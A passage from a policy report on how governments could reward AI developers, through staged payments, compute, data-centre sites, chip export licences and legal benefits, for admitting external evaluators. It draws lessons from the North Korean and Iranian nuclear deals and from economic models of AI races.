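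Smaller steps limit what either side can lose at once, but the developer can still gain by stopping before the last one. With ten steps that each cost 4 and pay 10, the last step would earn the developer 6, still less than the 20 it would gain by stopping. The provider would miss only a tenth of the evaluation, but it might be the most important tenth, because the developer gains more from stopping when evaluators are close to finding something damaging. If the developer expected the third of the four steps to expose a serious fault, and avoiding this were worth 50, it would stop before that step under either schedule.

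The last step is easier to secure if the developer expects to deal with the provider again. If finishing gave the developer a 10% chance of a second agreement worth 60, the last of the four equal payments would be worth 21 to it, just enough for it to complete the step. Fearon (1998) notes in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that this kind of last-round problem is fragile in models of repeated dealing. It can disappear if the parties don't know which round will be the last.

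### Rewards that a provider can take back

In this example the developer keeps every payment, as it would keep cash or delivered chips. Licences and cloud compute are easier to stage because the provider can withdraw them. Suppose the developer instead receives a licence worth 10 a month and loses it on the day it stops cooperating. Completing the last step costs the developer 10 and means giving up the 20 it would gain by stopping, so it will finish as long as the licence has more than three months left. The provider doesn't need to hold back a large final payment. It can also cancel the licence if it discovers months later that the developer concealed something.

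A developer cannot take back access in the same way. It can close an evaluator's account, but she will still remember any training method she has learned. By exchanging access for a licence, the developer therefore gives up information permanently, while the government can still cancel the licence. The developer might reasonably ask for a minimum term, or for compensation if the government cancels without proof of a breach. It might also ask to disclose its most sensitive information last, after the government has shown whether it keeps its promises. North Korea insisted on much the same order in the 1990s.

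### North Korea before the Agreed Framework

Reardon's history of the North Korean dispute includes all three forms of offer, beginning with a conditional one that failed. In 1985 the Soviet Union, at American urging, promised North Korea four reactors if it joined the NPT. North Korea joined, but the Soviet Union never delivered the reactors, and North Korea put off the treaty's mandatory inspections until 1992. The IAEA contributed to the delay by sending the wrong form, a mistake it discovered only when an 18-month deadline expired. The Soviet offer was also flawed because it rewarded North Korea for signing the treaty, which it could do before admitting any inspectors.

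The United States started with small gifts. From 1988 it relaxed travel restrictions, allowed humanitarian exports and let its diplomats hold real conversations with North Koreans. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush withdrew ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons from bases around the world, mainly in the hope that the Soviet Union would do the same, and extended the withdrawal to all American nuclear weapons in Korea. North Korea had demanded this but still hesitated to accept inspectors, and asked to inspect military sites in the South in return. The United States and South Korea supported such inspections and offered to suspend Team Spirit, their annual joint exercise, if North Korea accepted inspections too. North Korea signed an inspection agreement in January 1992.

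Reardon thinks the American moves succeeded partly because they addressed a real security concern and partly because the United States gave something valuable before receiving anything. This is plausible, but North Korea signed only after further offers, at least one of them conditional. The withdrawal may have made those offers more believable without being enough on its own.

Inspectors made six visits between May 1992 and February 1993. North Korea had declared that it separated about 90 grams of plutonium once, but the inspectors' samples indicated that it had separated plutonium at least three times. North Korea refused their request to examine two hidden waste sites. The United States and South Korea had threatened to resume the Team Spirit exercise unless North Korea gave way, and they resumed it in March 1993. Four days after the exercise began, North Korea announced that it would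 leave the NPT.

Suspending the exercise was a reward the two allies could withdraw, and they withdrew it when North Korea denied access. North Korea saw this as a betrayal and escalated instead of complying. In June, the United States signed a joint statement that repeated promises of non-aggression already contained in the United Nations Charter. This conceded almost nothing, but North Korea responded by suspending its departure from the treaty.

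The United States then made further high-level talks conditional on North Korea's progress with both the IAEA and South Korea. Reardon argues this was a mistake because it let two parties with different interests decide whether American diplomacy could continue. It also cut off the talks in which the two sides could have settled their differences. A provider that refuses to discuss terms until a developer has admitted evaluators could create the same problem.

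### The schedule agreed in 1994

By June 1994 the dispute had come close to war. Former President Jimmy Carter then travelled to North Korea and secured a freeze on its nuclear work while talks resumed. In October the two governments signed the Agreed Framework. According to the text in the IAEA's *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* (1994), they were to act in this order:

| Deadline | United States and its partners | North Korea |
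|---|---|---|
| Within one month | Having given written assurances about reactors and fuel, prepare deliveries | Freezes its reactors and related facilities under IAEA monitoring |
| Within three months | Begin delivering oil, rising to 500,000 tons a year, and reduce trade barriers | Reduces trade barriers |
| Within six months, if possible | Sign a contract to supply new reactors | Allows routine inspections outside the frozen sites once the contract exists |
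| When much of the reactor project is complete | Hold back key nuclear components | Satisfies the IAEA about its past nuclear activities |
| By 2003, as a target | Complete the reactors | Finishes dismantling its old facilities |

The new reactors were of a type less suited to making plutonium for weapons. Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, explained that neither side had enough trust to take a large step first, so "there had to be a series of smaller steps". Either side could reverse the early steps. The United States could stop delivering oil, and North Korea could restart its reactor because it kept its facilities and used fuel.

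Inspections of North Korea's past activities came late in the schedule. North Korea gained bargaining power from other states' uncertainty about how much plutonium it had, and inspectors would permanently end that uncertainty by measuring the plutonium. But it had to allow these inspections before it received the key nuclear components. The United States would therefore still have held a large part of the reward when the most difficult disclosure was due, as in the example with the larger last payment.

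President Clinton supported the agreement with a letter to Kim Jong Il, North Korea's leader. He promised to use the full powers of his office to provide energy if the planned supplies failed, as long as North Korea kept its side of the agreement and Congress approved. One weakness of this conditional offer was that Clinton could not guarantee Congress's approval.

### Competing accounts of the collapse

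North Korea froze the main facilities. According to the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), the consortium responsible for the new reactors, these were an operating reactor, two reactors under construction and a partly complete reprocessing plant. Reardon estimates that together they could have produced enough plutonium for up to 40 weapons a year.

The American side soon fell behind. KEDO signed the supply contract in December 1995, almost eight months after the target date. According to Reardon, the oil also arrived late, the United States failed to lift sanctions as promised, and builders had not broken ground on the reactors when Clinton left office in 2001. Meanwhile, North Korea tested a missile and began seeking centrifuges to enrich uranium, probably in 1997 or 1998, though the date is disputed. In November 2002 President George W. Bush's administration announced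 it would stop supplying oil. North Korea restarted plutonium production within two months and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

Hardliners in Washington had always believed that North Korea was determined to build weapons and would use any agreement to gain time. Reardon puts most of the blame on Bush's more coercive policy, under which North Korea produced nearly all of its plutonium. He also puts some of the blame on the deal's staged structure. The largest rewards lay years ahead, so they depended on future politicians, and opponents could wait until they had the power to end the deal.

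The plutonium freeze held for eight years and ended soon after the oil supply did, which supports Reardon. But North Korea probably began seeking centrifuges while the oil was still arriving, and that supports the hardliners. In November 2010, a few months after Reardon finished his dissertation, North Korea showed American visitors a large enrichment plant. He had seen little reason to think that enrichment would add many weapons in the foreseeable future.

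The schedule may also have made concealment easier. North Korea did not have to satisfy inspectors fully until the reactors were well advanced, so every construction delay postponed the inspections that might have found a second programme. A provider that leaves the deepest access until last should therefore be sure it can deliver the earlier rewards on time.

In 2007 the United States agreed to provide oil and $400 million in aid in exchange for another freeze. Reardon considers this essentially a return to 1994, except that North Korea by then had much more plutonium.

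### The Iran deal and snapback

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and closer inspection in return for sanctions relief. The United States and its European allies feared that Russia or China would veto any later attempt to restore United Nations sanctions. The negotiators therefore agreed on a snapback, a rule that quickly restores lifted sanctions when one side finds a breach.

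A party that believed Iran had seriously broken its commitments could notify the Security Council. The old sanctions then returned automatically unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep the sanctions relief in place. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so a single one could restore the sanctions over the others' objections.

This protected the providers against a breach by Iran, but Iran had no equivalent protection. In 2018 the United States left the agreement and restored its own sanctions, even though inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was within the agreed limits. Iran could not restore the trade it lost. From 2019 it exceeded the limits step by step, and in 2021 it reduced inspectors' access. When the United States tried to trigger the snapback in 2020, most Security Council members replied that it had lost that right by leaving.

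Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback in August 2025, two months after Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites. They regarded the sanctions as back in force from September, but Russia and China rejected this. The dispute was still unresolved a year later. Middle East Monitor's *Permanent 5 members clash in UN Security Council over Iran sanctions snapback* (2026) covered a Council meeting about it in September. Kossaify (2026), in *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*, reported that the sanctions committee could not function. Iran's government claims that the snapback has failed, according to *Iran slams Western UN referral push as ‘desperate action’* (2026) by the state broadcaster PressTV.

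The snapback has not restored inspectors' access either. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September 2026 but no other facility, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The IAEA does not know what has happened to about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium that Iran had before the 2025 strikes. At the Security Council in October, its director general, Rafael Grossi, asked for immediate access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Iran blames the American and Israeli attacks for the standoff, and those attacks make it impossible to judge how well the snapback would have worked alone.

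The dispute has also made it harder to offer Iran a new reward. The United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June 2026 that opened 60 days of negotiations. Arab News' *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal* (2026) explained that the United States might struggle to deliver economic relief because the Security Council was divided. By late 2026 the talks were deadlocked and the two countries were still at war, according to The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end ‘stonewalling’ on nuclear site inspections*. The IAEA has suggested that Iran readmit inspectors through "incremental steps", which could help build confidence for a wider agreement.

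A government could apply the snapback's main idea to AI by making a developer's licence lapse 30 days after evaluators report that the developer denied them agreed access, unless officials decide to keep the licence in force. Officials who wanted to avoid a confrontation could then no longer protect the developer by doing nothing. To avoid the weakness of the Iran deal, the government would also need to protect the developer, for example with automatic compensation if it withdrew the licence without proof of a breach.

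### Osgood's case for moving first

The American psychologist Charles Osgood made the best-known case for unconditional first moves in 1962. He worried that the United States and the Soviet Union were too suspicious of each other to trust an offer to negotiate. He proposed that one side announce a small concession, explain its purpose, invite the other side to reciprocate, and carry out the concession on schedule regardless of the response. If the other side reciprocated, the first side would make a larger concession. If the other side took advantage, the first side would respond firmly but no more than necessary. It would keep enough weapons to defend itself throughout. Osgood called this GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction.

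A concession that nobody demanded is harder to dismiss as a bargaining trick. It can also be worth making even if a response is unlikely. If it leaves the provider 5 units worse off and a response would be worth 20 units, the provider gains on average when the concession has more than a 25% chance of producing a response.

Supporters often cite President Kennedy's announcement in June 1963 that the United States would not be the first to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Within two months the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had signed a treaty banning such tests. Similarly, after President Bush announced the withdrawal of tactical nuclear weapons in 1991, the Soviet Union announced similar cuts within weeks. But neither case shows that the first move caused the response. The superpowers had negotiated over nuclear tests for years before 1963 and had recently come close to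 war over Cuba. In 1991 the Soviet Union was falling apart, so it had its own reasons to bring its weapons under tighter control.

Critics of GRIT also object that the other side can keep the gift and do nothing, or treat it as a sign of weakness and demand more, as North Korea arguably did in late 1991. A gift alone also doesn't satisfy the compliance condition. Osgood's plan partly answers the critics by making later concessions depend on the other side's response. Only the first move is unconditional, and after that GRIT closely resembles a staged offer without a written schedule.

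GRIT was also meant to reduce mutual fear, which may not be the main obstacle in AI. Government generosity will not persuade a developer that refuses evaluators because it wants to release its model next week. Unconditional moves are more promising when the developer distrusts the provider. For example, a government could publicly commit to keeping evaluators' notes away from its intelligence agencies, and let an outside body check that it does. A foreign developer might then be more willing to consider an evaluation.

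### Why a long future can delay agreement

Fearon shows that a long future makes an agreement easier to enforce but can make it harder to reach, so a developer that cares about its future dealings with a government may not be easier to work with. In his model, two states first bargain over which of two agreements to adopt, and each holds out in the hope that the other will give in. They then carry out the agreement, and either can cheat for a while before the other notices. Once cheating is noticed, cooperation ends for good.

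If cooperation produces a benefit of 1 each year, a state that receives a share z will keep the agreement when

rΔ ≤ ln[(a + c)/(a − z)].

Here r is the rate at which the state discounts the future, and Δ is the time it takes to detect and respond to cheating. A state that cheats gains an amount a each year until the other state responds, and both states lose an amount c each year once cooperation has ended. A state that cares more about the future has a smaller r, so it can keep cooperating even if detection is slow.

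Unless one state gives in immediately, the average wait before they reach an agreement is

(x − y)/(r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]),

where x and y are the first state's shares under the two possible agreements, and c₁ and c₂ are the two states' yearly costs without one. A smaller r now makes the wait longer. Better terms are worth more if they will last for many years, and a state that cares about the distant future loses less by waiting.

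Suppose the states are choosing between a 60–40 split and a 40–60 split, a is 5, and each state's cost without an agreement is 0.5. If r is 0.1, either agreement will hold as long as the states can detect cheating within about 1.8 years, and the average wait is 1.1 years. If r falls to 0.05, both times double.

The state that loses less without an agreement can wait longer. In another version of the model, each state knows its own loss but knows only that the other's lies between 1 and 2. A state with a loss of 2 gives in immediately, while one with a loss of 1.5 will hold out for up to about four years if r is 0.1. A developer that can freely release untested models is in a strong position because it also loses little while the talks continue.

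The North Korean talks partly fit Fearon's model. Reardon finds that by October 1993 the two sides had proposed much the same exchange but argued for another year, mostly about timing. However, he attributes much of the delay to American preconditions and poor communication, which the model leaves out. The model also allows only two agreements, whereas a provider and a developer could look for a compromise between their preferred terms.

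Fearon finds that states hold out for less time when the benefits of an agreement will end sooner. A provider could therefore negotiate over one model at a time and rely on the prospect of renewal to encourage compliance. This will help less if the developer expects the first agreement to set the terms for every later one. Fearon also warns that states have no reason to bargain seriously over an agreement they expect to be unenforceable. A developer that accepts every term without argument may expect that nobody will check its compliance.

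### Choosing a form for AI evaluation

A plain conditional offer works best when the evaluation is short and the developer trusts the provider to deliver the reward. The best example is a domestic developer with an enforceable contract, because it can go to court if the government breaks its promise. Ideally, the government should be able to withdraw the reward, so that the developer still has something to lose after the evaluators leave.

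Staging is better when an evaluation is long or neither side trusts the other, as is likely with a foreign developer. The developer could begin with tests that expose few secrets, then move on to internal records and staff interviews after the provider has made several payments. The provider should hold back enough of the reward to make the last step worthwhile for the developer. It should avoid schedules that last beyond the next election, since a new government may not honour them.

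Staging also takes time. If a developer waits for each payment before starting the next step, and officials take three weeks to approve each payment, a four-step evaluation will last nine weeks longer. Few developers would accept this shortly before a release. The provider could approve payments within a day or two by checking logs and dates, or it could treat each new model as one step and ask for deeper access each time.

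Unconditional offers make the most sense when they are small or make cooperation easier, as a secure testing room does. They are also useful when distrust prevents talks from starting, provided the provider can accept losing the first gift. They are least suitable for cash or large deliveries of chips, which a developer could use to train a more capable model without ever giving an evaluator access.

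## Offering compute, chips and data centre sites

A large delivery of chips makes a poor unconditional gift, but it could be a strong conditional reward, because nobody can train an advanced model without compute. A government has four main ways to help developers get compute. It can give them time on computers it owns or rents, or pay part of the bill when they rent computing power from a company. It can license the export of advanced chips to foreign developers. It can also offer land, electricity or faster permits to companies that want to build data centres.

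| Reward | Who controls it | Can the provider take it back? | Who needs it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public computing time | The government or public laboratory that runs the computers | Yes, at almost any time | Start-ups and academic groups |
| Subsidised compute | Whoever pays the subsidy | It can stop future payments | Developers whose budgets limit their training |
| Chip export licences | The exporting country's government | It can refuse further licences but can seldom recover delivered chips | Foreign developers without good chips of their own |
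| Land, power and permits | National and local governments, and electricity suppliers | In principle, but with difficulty once a data centre exists | The largest developers and the companies that build for them |

### What small and large developers lack

Public computing time is the easiest of these rewards to withdraw, but the largest developers hardly need it. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). If a government offered $5 million of computing time, it would cover a quarter of a start-up's $20 million annual compute bill, but only 0.025% of a large company's $20 billion bill. The start-up might accept a month of testing in return, but the large company would have no reason to, and it is more likely to have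 the models that evaluators most need to examine.

Large developers have more trouble finding sites, electricity and enough of the newest chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimated that by 2030 the largest training run could require tens of millions of advanced chips and 5 gigawatts of power, as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce. Local opposition makes sites even harder to find. Cook (2026), in *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*, cites an August poll in which roughly three in five American adults opposed new data centres in their area. A government that can provide a site with its own power supply can therefore offer something even a very rich developer may struggle to buy.

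### How the price of compute affects safety

Cheaper compute can make a developer more careful or less careful. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study this with a model in which developers compete to be first with a new AI system. Each developer buys compute at a given price and divides it between performance, which helps it win, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. If Xₚ is the compute it spends on performance and Xₛ the compute it spends on safety, it achieves

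p = B·Xₚᵝ and s = A·Xₛᵅ·p⁻ᶿ.

Here p is performance, s is safety, and A and B measure how productive the developer is at each. The exponents α and β determine how quickly safety and performance improve with more compute. The most important number is θ, which measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it becomes more capable. Each developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, and its chance of not causing a disaster is s/(1 + s). The winner receives a prize unless there is a disaster, which harms everyone.

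Jensen and colleagues find that when developers are identical, a higher price of compute makes a disaster less likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β. A higher price makes developers buy less compute for both performance and safety research. This improves safety only if the drop in performance reduces risk by more than the drop in safety research increases it.

For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer has a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster. Compute then becomes cheaper, and the developer buys four times as much for each purpose. If θ is 0.5, its chance of avoiding a disaster rises to about 93%. If θ is 1.5, it falls to about 86%. A government that subsidises everyone's compute without knowing θ could therefore make a disaster either less or more likely. Jensen and colleagues cite some evidence that safety improves predictably with compute on certain tests, but acknowledge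 that researchers have studied this far less than compute's effect on performance.

### Whom to subsidise

A government could instead subsidise only some developers. Jensen and colleagues find that it can make a disaster as unlikely as it wants by giving one developer a large enough subsidy. The rivals can then no longer compete, so the subsidised developer can spend heavily on safety. A smaller subsidy may make a disaster more likely, because it intensifies the race without ending it. The result also assumes that the prize for winning is fixed. A developer that wants a more capable system for its own sake might keep spending on performance after its rivals had fallen behind.

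With moderate subsidies, the best choice of recipient depends on the developers:

- **One developer is more productive.** Jensen and colleagues give an example in which one developer is twice as productive at improving performance and a subsidy halves the price of compute. If making systems more capable makes them moderately harder to keep safe, it is best to subsidise only the more productive developer, because its larger lead reduces the pressure on it. If this effect is very strong, no subsidy at all is best.
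- **One developer thinks safety is harder to achieve.** If only the winner can cause a disaster and the developers disagree enough, it is safer to subsidise the more worried one. With smaller disagreements, subsidising it can make a disaster more likely.
- **One developer thinks a disaster would be costlier.** It is often safer to subsidise its less worried rival. The rival then feels less pressure to cut corners, while the worried developer remains fairly careful without help.

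These findings come from numerical solutions at selected values, and Jensen and colleagues say they are not strict mathematical results. The model also assumes that developers know each other's characteristics and cannot leave the race. Still, the model gives a government good reason to be wary of giving a modest discount to just the developer that seems most responsible.

### Subsidies with conditions

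The same three researchers later compared plain subsidies with more targeted measures. In the first, developers pay less for compute that they use for safety research. In the second, an outside auditor examines each developer's spending plans, and those that will reach a set level of safety receive a subsidy on all their spending. In the third, developers that fail the audit pay a penalty. *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, a summary of this work, ranks the measures roughly as follows:

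1. Certification-based subsidies and penalties can be much more effective than the other measures, both in the safety they produce and in what they cost.
2. Subsidies for safety research come next.
3. Plain compute subsidies, which developers can spend as they like, do least for safety.

Subsidies for safety research probably do less because developers can shift their own money to other work. If a government halves the price of compute for safety research, a developer that spent $40 million on it can buy the same amount for $20 million and spend the other $20 million on performance. The *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a tax credit designed to limit this problem. The credit would cover 25% of qualifying spending on AI security research and responsible development, but only if a company spent more than it did the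 year before.

In the certification scheme, developers qualify based on how safe they will be after receiving the subsidy rather than how safe they seemed before, because a developer that was careful when compute was expensive may become less careful when it is cheap. The subsidy could also provoke its rivals into taking more risks. *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation* adds that developers might welcome severe penalties if these stopped their rivals from cutting corners.

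*Safe AI Made in the EU* (2024), from the German economic research institute ZEW, proposes that the European Union pay fixed sums to developers that reach safety milestones. Any such scheme requires money and reliable checks. In Tsoy's model of the AI market, subsidies raise both safety spending and profits, but they cost the regulator money, and the model assumes that the regulator can enforce its rules perfectly.

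None of these models covers evaluator access, so applying them to it is an inference. The certification scheme seems the easiest to adapt, because it already requires an auditor to see inside the company. A provider could require an agreed level of access instead of a level of safety. The subsidy could also be large enough to matter. A 20% discount on a $600 million compute bill is worth $120 million, more than the $111 million forfeitable reward needed in the earlier example without a fine. But the safety benefits found in the models would not automatically carry over, since a developer can admit evaluators and still spend very little on safety.

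### Biden's order on federal sites

The United States came close to exchanging data centre sites for evaluation in January 2025. On 14 January, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14141, directing the Defense and Energy Departments to lease federal land to companies for data centres capable of training the most advanced models. Tenants had to build and own the data centres at their own expense and pay market rent, so the government was offering suitable land and faster permits but no subsidy.

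According to the text in the Federal Register's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), the departments were to include several duties in each lease:

- The data centre's owner or operator would sign a memorandum with the AI Safety Institute, the body now called CAISI, "to facilitate collaborative research and evaluations". The memorandum would cover any model developed, run or stored at the site, and its purpose would be to assess national-security and other significant risks.
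- It would work with the government on regular assessments of what those models meant for national security.
- It would follow security standards to protect the site and the model weights.
- It would plan to offer spare computing capacity to start-ups and small firms.

The first duty is close to the kind of conditional offer this report examines, but the order did not specify how many days evaluators would have, what they could see or whether they could publish their findings. A company could have signed the memorandum and then argued over every request. The departments also had to include these duties only as far as they judged them consistent with their legal powers and the public interest.

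Evaluators could have missed the most dangerous models too. The memorandum covered models at the federal site, so a developer could have trained and run a sensitive model at a private data centre instead. The order bound the data centre's owner or operator, which might not have developed the models. An owner would have needed a similar clause in its contracts with the developers that rented its computers.

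Biden (2025) also promised in *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order on Advancing U.S. Leadership* that some of the new capacity would go to small businesses and start-ups. This would have let the government offer them computing time without buying the computers itself, although the order required tenants only to develop plans to provide it.

### Revocation before any lease

President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025, just over six months after Biden signed it. The revocation is one sentence in Trump's own order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), which offers data centre builders federal land, loans, grants and tax incentives but does not require model evaluations. In the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), the administration objected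 to the "DEI and climate requirements" in Biden's order but did not mention evaluation. The evaluation requirement may therefore have been revoked only because it was in the same order.

No company appears to have signed a lease under Biden's order. The departments were supposed to choose proposals by the end of June 2025, but on 24 July the Energy Department was still only planning to invite companies to develop four sites, according to GAIN's *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* (2025). Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025) reported that it requested proposals for three of them in September. The Army was still negotiating in 2026, when it conditionally chose the investment firm Carlyle for a site in Texas and the data centre company CyrusOne for one in Utah. The U.S. Army's *Army reaches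 conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* linked these projects to Trump's order.

The episode therefore doesn't show whether developers would have accepted evaluation in return for land, but it suggests that a promise in an executive order is unreliable until the parties sign a contract. A lease signed in June 2025 would probably have kept its terms after the revocation unless the parties agreed to change them.

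### The difficulty of taking back a site

A company that has built a data centre on government land should be more likely to keep its promises if it could lose the site for breaking them. But that risk may also deter companies from building there. National Law Review's *U.S. Army Seeks Power Generation and Data Center Development at Nine Bases* (2026) explains that American law generally limits leases on military land to five years and lets the military revoke them. The military can offer longer leases and waive its right to revoke them if this serves national defence or the public interest. In November 2026 the Army offered initial terms of 25 years at nine bases.

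Banks are unlikely to finance a billion-dollar building that the government can repossess over a dispute about documents. Officials would also hesitate to close a data centre that provided jobs and electricity. The threat to end the lease could therefore be too severe for developers to accept and for the government to carry out.

A government could instead make smaller benefits, such as a rent discount or permission to expand, depend on cooperation. In July 2026, the Energy Department's nuclear security agency chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a phased lease for a 1-gigawatt data centre at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina (NNSA, 2026). In a lease like this, the government could offer the second phase only if evaluators had received their agreed access during the first. The developer would keep what it had already built, so lenders would face less risk.

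Federal land is also a stronger incentive when developers have fewer good alternatives. The National Law Review reports that developers appeared wary of military sites in 2025, when they could build on comparable private land without the same restrictions. Local opposition to data centres has since made bases more attractive. The Army has also become more demanding. It will consider only proposals that include a power plant, and developers must supply the base with electricity for at least 14 days if the grid fails. None of the terms that the National Law Review describes concerns model evaluation, but a government that can set such conditions could presumably ask for model testing too.

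### Chip export licences in 2025 and 2026

Export licences may be the most powerful of these rewards for foreign developers, particularly Chinese ones, because American companies design the best AI chips. The government issues the licence to the seller, so it can influence the developer only by refusing to approve it as a customer.

In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese buyers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese customers. These included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

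Lau and colleagues give no indication that the government asked these buyers to admit evaluators, but the episode shows how hard such a condition would be to enforce. Until November 2026, Chinese developers could rent computing power on restricted chips from data centres in other countries, so they lost less if the United States refused a licence. The Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November to address the loophole.

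Enforcement was also slow and open to political pressure. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and major Nvidia customer, had smuggled chips. The New York Times, as summarised by Lau and colleagues, reported that the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025 after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. It added Megaspeed to its list of restricted companies only on 23 November 2026, after a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive drew public attention to the case.

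This experience suggests that the chance of detection, p, is lower for chips than a government might hope, and that the threatened loss is less certain. It also shows that both the seller and the buyer may want sales to continue. Nvidia would lose money if the government cut off a customer for refusing evaluation, so it would have a reason to lobby for that customer.

Foreign developers also have reason to doubt that they would receive the reward. While the administration was approving chips for China, members of Congress were trying to ban such sales permanently. The think tank Third Way complains in *Check Before Launch* that the administration lifted export restrictions on an Anthropic model without explaining what had changed. A Chinese company that gave evaluators access in return for chips could find six months later that the sale had been banned. Delivering the chips in stages would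 limit this risk.

### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield proposes turning export controls into a treaty modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members of this Secure Chips Agreement would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that followed the safeguards of a new International AI Agency. To qualify, a country would need to regulate its leading developers and track its advanced chips. Belfield expects such regulation to include risk assessments before large training runs, audits of data centres and independent tests before release. Evaluators might need the model weights for these tests.

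Under the agreement, governments would thus exchange chips for oversight with each other, and each would then have to get its own developers to cooperate. Belfield suggests using the same reward at home, by letting only companies that submit to oversight accumulate enough chips for the largest training runs. This would be closer to a sanction for domestic developers, because they can currently buy those chips without permission.

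The plan has four phases:

1. Manufacturers give each advanced chip a unique identifier, and a registry records who owns it.
2. Companies keep a record of who is responsible for each chip, and inspectors carry out random audits to look for missing ones.
3. Manufacturers add security features to the chips. One would estimate a chip's location from how long it takes to answer a signal. Another would slow the chip or switch it off unless it regularly received an electronic certificate.
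4. Members stop supplying chips to countries that do not follow the safeguards.

The certificates would let a provider disable chips it had already delivered. Even without them, Belfield argues, a country could not stockpile enough chips to stay competitive, because new chips make older ones outdated so quickly. Future supplies would then work like the annual payments in Spaniel's model. With certificates, however, a foreign developer would have to trust another government not to switch off its data centre over an unrelated dispute.

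Belfield gives three objections to his proposal. The first is that chip controls encourage smuggling, home-grown chips and methods that need less compute. The second is that excluded countries may see the agreement as unfair, just as critics see the nuclear treaty as unfair. The third is that China may see it as hostile. He replies that existing export controls already create the first problem, that smuggling is on a fairly small scale, and that the agreement would at least give China a way to regain access to chips.

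The last reply is persuasive in principle, since a country has no reason to cooperate if nothing it does can lift the ban. But Belfield thinks the new agency would more likely consist of American allies without China. His 2024 view of smuggling also looks optimistic given the loophole in overseas rental and the Megaspeed case. The proposal is strongest for countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which Belfield describes as large importers of advanced chips without effective regulation of frontier AI. They have more to gain from a reliable supply than from building their own chip industries.

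### Does rewarding developers with compute speed up AI?

A developer that receives more compute may use it to build a more dangerous system sooner. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2020) finds in a model of technology races that rewarding developers for following safety measures can speed up development while ensuring that they make safe choices. Whether faster development is acceptable depends on how much the safety measures achieve, and external evaluation only finds dangers and does not remove them.

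As an invented example, suppose 10% of a developer's models have a serious fault, and outside testing raises the chance of finding it before release from 40% to 70%. The share of models released with an undetected fault falls from 6% to 3%. If the extra compute offered as a reward also lets the developer release three models in a period instead of two, the expected number of faulty releases still falls, from 0.12 to 0.09. With four models, it would stay at 0.12. The example favours the reward by treating all faults as equally harmful, since extra compute also makes models more capable and their faults may then do more harm.

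The size of the problem depends partly on whether the reward adds compute. A discount on chips that a developer would have bought anyway mostly saves the developer money, though it may spend the savings on more chips. An export licence or a powered site may allow training that could not otherwise happen, which is also why large developers value them more than public computing time.

If chips are scarce, a government could give cooperative developers priority without increasing the total supply. This would speed up some developers and slow down others, which could backfire if those slowed down reacted by neglecting safety, as they sometimes do in Jensen and colleagues' model. The government should therefore offer priority to every developer that meets the terms. It could also require evaluation of every model trained with the extra compute, as Biden's order would have done at federal sites.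 Developers that received more compute would then have to accept more scrutiny.

Evaluation might also slow the race a little. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two companies find it harder to hold back if they can hide their capabilities from each other. Outside testing could reduce rivals' uncertainty about each other's capabilities, but only if evaluators published enough of the results, which many developers would resist. A government that considers extra compute too dangerous could offer a reward that doesn't include it.

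## Offering licences and legal protection

A legal benefit costs a government little money and gives a developer no extra computing power. It could be permission to operate, protection from some lawsuits, or relief from overlapping rules. Lawmakers have combined the law with external evaluation in four main ways:

| Design | What the developer gives | What it gets | Who can take it back | Example |
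|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for the developer | Access for evaluators, and whatever else the licence requires | Permission to operate | The licensing body | Jayapal's proposed AI charters |
| Licence for the evaluator | Access for a licensed evaluator, whom it also pays | Nothing directly, since the evaluator holds the licence | The government can revoke the evaluator's licence | The FRONTIER Act |
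| Safe harbour or lighter duties | Evaluation or disclosure, usually by choice | A defence in court, or an easier way to show compliance | A court or regulator | California's SB 813 as first proposed, the RISE Act and the EU code of practice |
| Plain duty | Access for an auditor | Nothing | There is no reward to withdraw | Illinois' SB 315 |

Under an evaluator licensing scheme, the law still requires a developer to accept evaluation and penalises it for refusing, much as it would under a plain duty. Licensing evaluators mainly changes who decides whether the evaluation was good enough.

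### A charter for AI companies

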